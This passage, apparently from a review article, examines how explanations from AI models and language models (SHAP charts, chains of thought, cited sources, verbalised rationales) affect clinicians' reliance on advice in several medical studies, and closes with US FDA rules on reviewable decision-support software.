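The proposed mechanism looks plausible when the comparison is with the differential diagnosis. Radiologists who saw a list usually followed its first entry even when it was wrong, perhaps because five named options made the list seem complete. But radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with a chain of thought as with a short answer, so there is no sign that the reasoning helped them detect mistakes. The clearest difference between those two groups, shown in the second row, is that radiologists with a chain of thought were more willing to accept a correct diagnosis that came with an incorrect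 explanation. That improves accuracy, but it suggests they weren't checking the reasoning very closely.

These percentages come from few cases. The model's diagnosis was wrong in four cases with a chain of thought, five with a short answer and seven with a differential diagnosis, not necessarily the same cases each time. Some radiologists may also have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own. A simpler explanation for the gain is that the model's advice was good. According to Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so a format that led radiologists to follow its advice more often would have helped whether or not they evaluated that advice well.

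### How the two experiments fit together

The two experiments measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though one seems to count against written explanations and the other in their favor. Kayser and colleagues gave everyone the same quality of advice and varied the explanation. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the 12.2-point gain is the benefit of advice and explanation together, compared with no help. The closest equivalent to the X-ray comparison is the 7.2-point gap between chain of thought and the short answer, and some of that gap may come from better diagnoses. The radiology experiment had no group with saliency maps, so its results can't show that text is better than a map.

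The readers also differed. An experienced radiologist who reads that a scan shows a blocked duct can look for the duct, while a medical student may have to trust the claim. If people over-rely on advice more when it is harder to check, as the maze experiments suggest, the same text could be safer for the radiologist. The chain of thought also gave readers more to check than a short passage in the style of a radiology report. This explanation remains a guess, because neither experiment varied both expertise and format while keeping the advice the same.

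Both experiments are consistent with the idea that a persuasive explanation makes people follow advice more often, which helps when the advice is usually right. In the radiology experiment, the group that saw differential diagnoses relied too much on the text.

### Advice with sources

A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), found both effects in the same physicians, although it used written dermatology questions instead of images. The researchers built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. In the experiment, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then read CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from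 70.8% to 82.6%.

The table uses Schemmer and colleagues' two measures of appropriate reliance and divides the cases by whether the physician thought any source supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one supporting source | No supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Kept right answers when the advice was wrong | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

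Looking for a supporting source was a sensible strategy, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians saw one and on 65.8% of the others. But when CORA was wrong and a source seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. These sources were misleading in the same way as the misleading explanations in the X-ray experiment, except that they were real documents instead of descriptions of the image.

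The physicians judged the support themselves, and some may have read the sources more generously because they had already decided to accept CORA's answer. Chanda and colleagues also had no group that saw the answers without sources, so they can't tell how many of the 15 mistakes the sources caused and how many the answers alone would have caused.

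## Clinical tests on patient records

Many models that use patient records predict something that hasn't happened yet, such as whether a patient will die next month. A radiologist who doubts a model's reading of an X-ray can look at the image again, but a doctor can check a prediction about the future only against the rest of the record and general medical knowledge. Researchers also find it harder to establish which of these predictions were wrong.

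Perhaps for this reason, much more of the research measures what clinicians think of explanations than what they do with them. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 heart studies. Almost half didn't evaluate their explanations, and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals.

### Prescribing blood and sepsis drugs

Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, did measure decisions. In their experiment, 63 surgeons and physicians prescribed blood products for patients in written cases, first alone and then with a model's recommendation. The researchers measured acceptance by how far each person moved towards the recommendation:

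weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (recommendation − first decision)

A surgeon who first orders two units of blood, then orders three after seeing a recommendation of four, has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the surgeon ignores the recommendation and 1 if the surgeon adopts it fully.

Acceptance was lowest when participants saw only the result, higher when they also saw a SHAP plot, and highest when a clinical explanation accompanied the plot. Their ratings of trust and usability followed the same order.

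This is good evidence that adding words to a chart can change what doctors prescribe. But the weight of advice rises whether the advice is right or wrong, so a higher value is an improvement only if the advice was better than the doctors' first orders. In the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, people did worse with text than with saliency maps when the AI was wrong. The blood study also doesn't show whether a language model could write such explanations accurately.

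Doctors' ratings of explanations are a poor guide to this kind of influence. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), intensive care doctors chose drug doses for patients with sepsis, sometimes with an AI's suggestion and an explanation of which features mattered. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness didn't correlate with how closely they followed the suggestions. The ratings were low, averaging 2.22 out of 5 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. Asked what evidence would matter for using such a system, doctors gave more weight to randomised trials (3.33) than to observational studies (3.01).

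*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulations with safe and unsafe AI recommendations. The unsafe recommendations drew significantly more attention, so the physicians probably noticed that something was wrong. But they didn't look appreciably more at any of the four types of explanation in those cases. Other information, such as the patient's data, may have been more useful to them. Physicians can't use an explanation to catch a mistake if they don't consult it when they suspect one.

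### Three explanations of a hospital admission

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, compared post hoc explanations with an inherently interpretable model. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, reviewed predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital or could stay at home. For each patient they saw three explanations:

- a SHAP chart for a boosted-tree model
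- a small decision tree, which a tool called AraucanaXAI fitted to cases similar to the patient's
- a Bayesian network, a separate model that shows in a diagram how the inputs and the outcome depend on one another

The clinicians rated SHAP highest for being easy to understand and for helping them decide, and the Bayesian network lowest. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation 72% of the time. Emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and the tree 36%, and one liked how closely the tree resembled the mental flowcharts used in emergency care. Two clinicians who thought aloud during the task spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree, and often skipped the network.

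The Bayesian network did badly even though its structure can be inspected. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the training video may not have explained it well enough. A model's readability depends on the reader, and ten busy clinicians given a short lesson have a harder time understanding a model than a developer who reviews all of it before deployment.

The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. The two clinicians who described themselves as skeptical of AI each agreed with 90% of the predictions.

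The clinicians may have over-relied on the model less than this result suggests. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic, and a clinician could reasonably disagree with the hospital's decision. The interviews suggest that many of the wrong predictions concerned borderline patients. Every clinician also saw the five correct predictions first, which may have built trust in the model. Most importantly, the study can't establish that explanations caused the agreement, because no group worked without explanations and nobody recorded a decision before seeing the model's.

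Tests on written cases can use a stronger design. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), clinicians chose antidepressants with a correct recommendation, an incorrect one or none. Five specialists had decided beforehand which drugs were good and bad choices for each patient, so the researchers didn't have to treat a past decision as the right answer.

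### A chatbot for gastrointestinal bleeding

In *Assessing the Usability of GutGPT*, Chan, You and colleagues (2023) tested a language model interface in simulated emergencies. The risk model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It estimates the risk that a patient with bleeding in the digestive tract will need hospital treatment, such as a transfusion, or die within 30 days. Doctors can change a patient's details on a dashboard and see how the risk changes. GutGPT, which runs on GPT-3.5, adds a chat where they can ask about the predicted risk and treatment guidelines.

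Doctors and medical students worked in teams of two to four around a mannequin with simulated vital signs and medical records. The researchers randomly assigned each team to use the dashboard alone or with GutGPT. The trial therefore tests what a chat adds to a dashboard, but not whether a chat could replace one.

Among the first 55 participants enrolled, trust rose in both groups. Ratings of ease of use rose particularly with GutGPT, but the intention to use such systems rose more with the dashboard alone. Chan and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was small. In a second phase, teams used either GutGPT or ordinary internet searches to manage further cases, and both groups improved on a test of the guidelines.

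The later report by Rajashekar and colleagues (2024), *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support System*, also found that the language model made the system easier to use and that answers with citations improved trust. Participants described the system as a team member that they used to confirm their first impressions and think through borderline decisions.

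Using a chatbot for confirmation is risky, because a plausible answer can make a wrong first impression feel certain. The simulation could have tested this, since every team had to decide whether to discharge, observe or admit its patients. But the preliminary results cover attitudes and test scores, not whether those decisions were right. They are consistent with the five-person heart disease study, where people found chat easier to use but didn't typically trust it more.

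### What clinicians say about explanations

Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns doctors when a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. All 15 saw the same patient case with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and an anchor. A counterfactual gives a change to the patient's values that would change the prediction. An anchor is a rule that is enough to determine the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. With the toy model and the clinic's 30% cut-off, "any patient with angina is high risk" would be an anchor.

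Most of the interviewees preferred SHAP because its graphics were intuitive. They valued counterfactuals because they suggested actions, and found anchors too superficial. An anchor can be superficial even when its rule is exactly true. The toy anchor explains the label but ignores age, which makes the difference between an estimate of 40% and one of 70%. With counterfactuals, the risk is that a change that would lower the model's estimate may not help the patient's heart. Haas and colleagues therefore warn against basing treatment on them without careful constraints.

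*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) found no significant change in satisfaction, trust or understanding when an explanation accompanied a clinical score. The paper compares answers about attitudes, although it describes the result as a lack of impact on decision-making. Less experienced staff found the tool more helpful even without an explanation.

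Clinicians can also find a simple scoring system easy to follow. The Centor score for strep throat gives points for a few signs, such as fever and the absence of a cough. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), participants rated their understanding of this score at 5.20 on average, compared with 4.97 for an AI system when it showed feature contributions and 4.82 when it showed similar examples. Only the difference between 5.20 and 4.82 was statistically significant. The contrast with the Bayesian network suggests that a model's size and familiarity matter more to clinicians than whether it counts as interpretable.

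Clinicians have given high ratings to language models that put feature attributions into words. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 12 cardiologists read reports in which a language model described SHAP values for heartbeat recordings. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper calls this a strong validation of its approach. But more trust is useful only if the cardiologists can tell a right prediction from a wrong one, and the survey didn't test that.

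Other evidence on trust is similarly thin. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (2024), a systematic review, found only three studies on tabular data. All three linked explanations to greater trust, but in two of them the results varied, and the researchers warned that badly used explanations can produce too much trust or too little. The third study, on drug-resistant bacteria in intensive care, didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

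### Adding SHAP values to a language model's prompt

A hospital could also give a language model the output of a risk model and have it write advice for the ward. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding this output improves the advice. They trained an XGBoost model to predict deaths in intensive care and selected 120 admissions. GPT-4o then interpreted each patient's risk factors and recommended tests and treatment. Its prompt contained the patient's data alone, the data and the predicted risk, or the data, the predicted risk and SHAP values.

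Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, scored the responses from 0 to 100 on 25 items covering qualities such as precision and applicability.

| Prompt | Patient data | Data and risk | Data, risk and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed instructions | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Detailed instructions over five turns | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Adding the predicted risk and SHAP values improved the score significantly with every prompt, but only by 1.2 to 5.3 points, while changing the prompt made a difference of about 20 points. With the best prompt, nearly all of the gain came from the predicted risk, and the SHAP values added 0.2 points.

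Claude's scores agreed closely with those of six clinicians on an earlier set of 90 responses. However, that set mixed all three prompts, and raters can easily agree when the quality of responses differs so much, so the agreement doesn't show that Claude can reliably detect a one-point difference. The scores also don't measure whether GPT-4o described the SHAP values correctly. Yeh and colleagues call their work a feasibility study, and no clinician used the advice to make a decision.

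### When the language model makes the prediction

A doctor could ask a chatbot for a patient's risk instead of using a risk model. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain, of whom 86 died in hospital. The researchers gave the same 18 facts about each patient to ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, and to an XGBoost model trained on 1,016 other patients from the same hospitals. They tried four ChatGPT prompts, with or without examples and with or without step-by-step reasoning.

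The table shows how many patients each method gave a risk of at least 50%, calculated from the reported rates. The last column is the probability that the method ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor.

| Method | Deaths flagged (of 86) | Survivors flagged (of 349) | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 50 | 17 | 91.3% |
| ChatGPT, plain request | 83 | 154 | 87.4% |
| ChatGPT, examples | 85 | 216 | 86.1% |
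| ChatGPT, reasoning | 77 | about 123 | 86.8% |
| ChatGPT, examples and reasoning | 77 | 115 | 86.4% |

ChatGPT ranked patients fairly well without training on this task, but its percentages weren't usable as risks. With every prompt, it gave more than 40% of the patients a risk of death of at least 50%, although only 20% died. The cut-offs that best separated patients who died from survivors were between 0.74 and 0.88 for ChatGPT and 0.16 for XGBoost. A hospital could correct for this by choosing a different cut-off, but it would need records of past outcomes, which it could also use to train a risk model.

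The wording of the request also changed how many survivors ChatGPT flagged, from 115 to 216. Some of this variation may be random, because the researchers submitted all 435 patients in a single batch for each prompt. ChatGPT might also do better with one patient at a time. Still, a doctor who asks why the risk is 70% will get reasons for a number that could have been quite different with different wording.

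Kuo and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to rank the 18 facts by importance and found only modest agreement with XGBoost's SHAP values. This compares one model's stated reasons with another model's behaviour, so it doesn't measure whether ChatGPT's explanations are faithful. XGBoost's ranking isn't a reliable medical standard either. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of models that predict intensive care deaths, in which SHAP rankings often differed from one another and from established medical knowledge.

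The researchers propose having a trained model estimate the risk and a language model assist with the reasoning. The language model's text would then be a verbalised explanation instead of a self-explanation.

### Faulty rationales as a warning sign

If a language model makes the diagnosis, its rationale might at least help doctors notice when the diagnosis is wrong. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability in medicine*, Savage and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 to imitate how doctors reason, such as by forming a differential diagnosis. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as with ordinary prompts. The researchers argue that doctors can use such a rationale to judge whether the answer is likely to be correct.

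The rationale doesn't need to be faithful for this to work. It only needs to contain visible faults more often when the diagnosis is wrong, like the highlighted punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 diagnoses right, and a doctor finds faults in some of its rationales:

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty rationale | 12 | 12 |
| No fault found | 68 | 8 |

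With these invented numbers, a fault in the rationale raises the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 20% to 50%. A fault is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a doctor who rejected every diagnosis with a faulty rationale would discard as many right answers as wrong ones. Finding no fault lowers the chance of a mistake only to about 11%, and the eight wrong diagnoses with faultless rationales are the hardest to catch.

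In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, every wrong diagnosis with a chain of thought came with an incorrect explanation, but radiologists followed these diagnoses about as often as wrong ones with a short answer. More capable models may also make fewer obvious errors in their explanations, even when the diagnosis is wrong, which would make wrong diagnoses harder to detect from the explanation.

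### Patient outcomes and the US rule on reviewable advice

None of these experiments shows that explanations make patients healthier. Wang and colleagues reviewed prediction models used around surgery and found no prospective trial that compared AI with explanations against the same AI without them. Some opaque tools have better evidence. In randomised trials, the Hypotension Prediction Index, a secret algorithm that warns of low blood pressure during surgery, reduced the total time patients spent with it. Wang and colleagues still want explanations for such tools, because without them clinicians can't inspect what drives an alert or audit unusual cases.

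US law gives developers a reason to provide explanations anyway. It exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if the software meets four criteria, one of which is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. The current non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reissued in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the validation results, along with relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. A short scoring table with a published validation study could meet this most directly, because a doctor can recalculate the result. SHAP values or a verbalised explanation could show how the inputs affected one patient's score, but developers would also need to supply the information about data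 and validation. A chatbot's self-explanation seems the weakest candidate, although a doctor could check any guidelines it cites. The recommendations don't include a test of faithfulness, so a clear but misleading explanation might satisfy them. Software that analyses X-rays can't qualify for the exemption by adding saliency maps, because a different criterion rules out software that analyses medical images. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify either, since doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives the example of software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, which remains a regulated device however good its explanations are.
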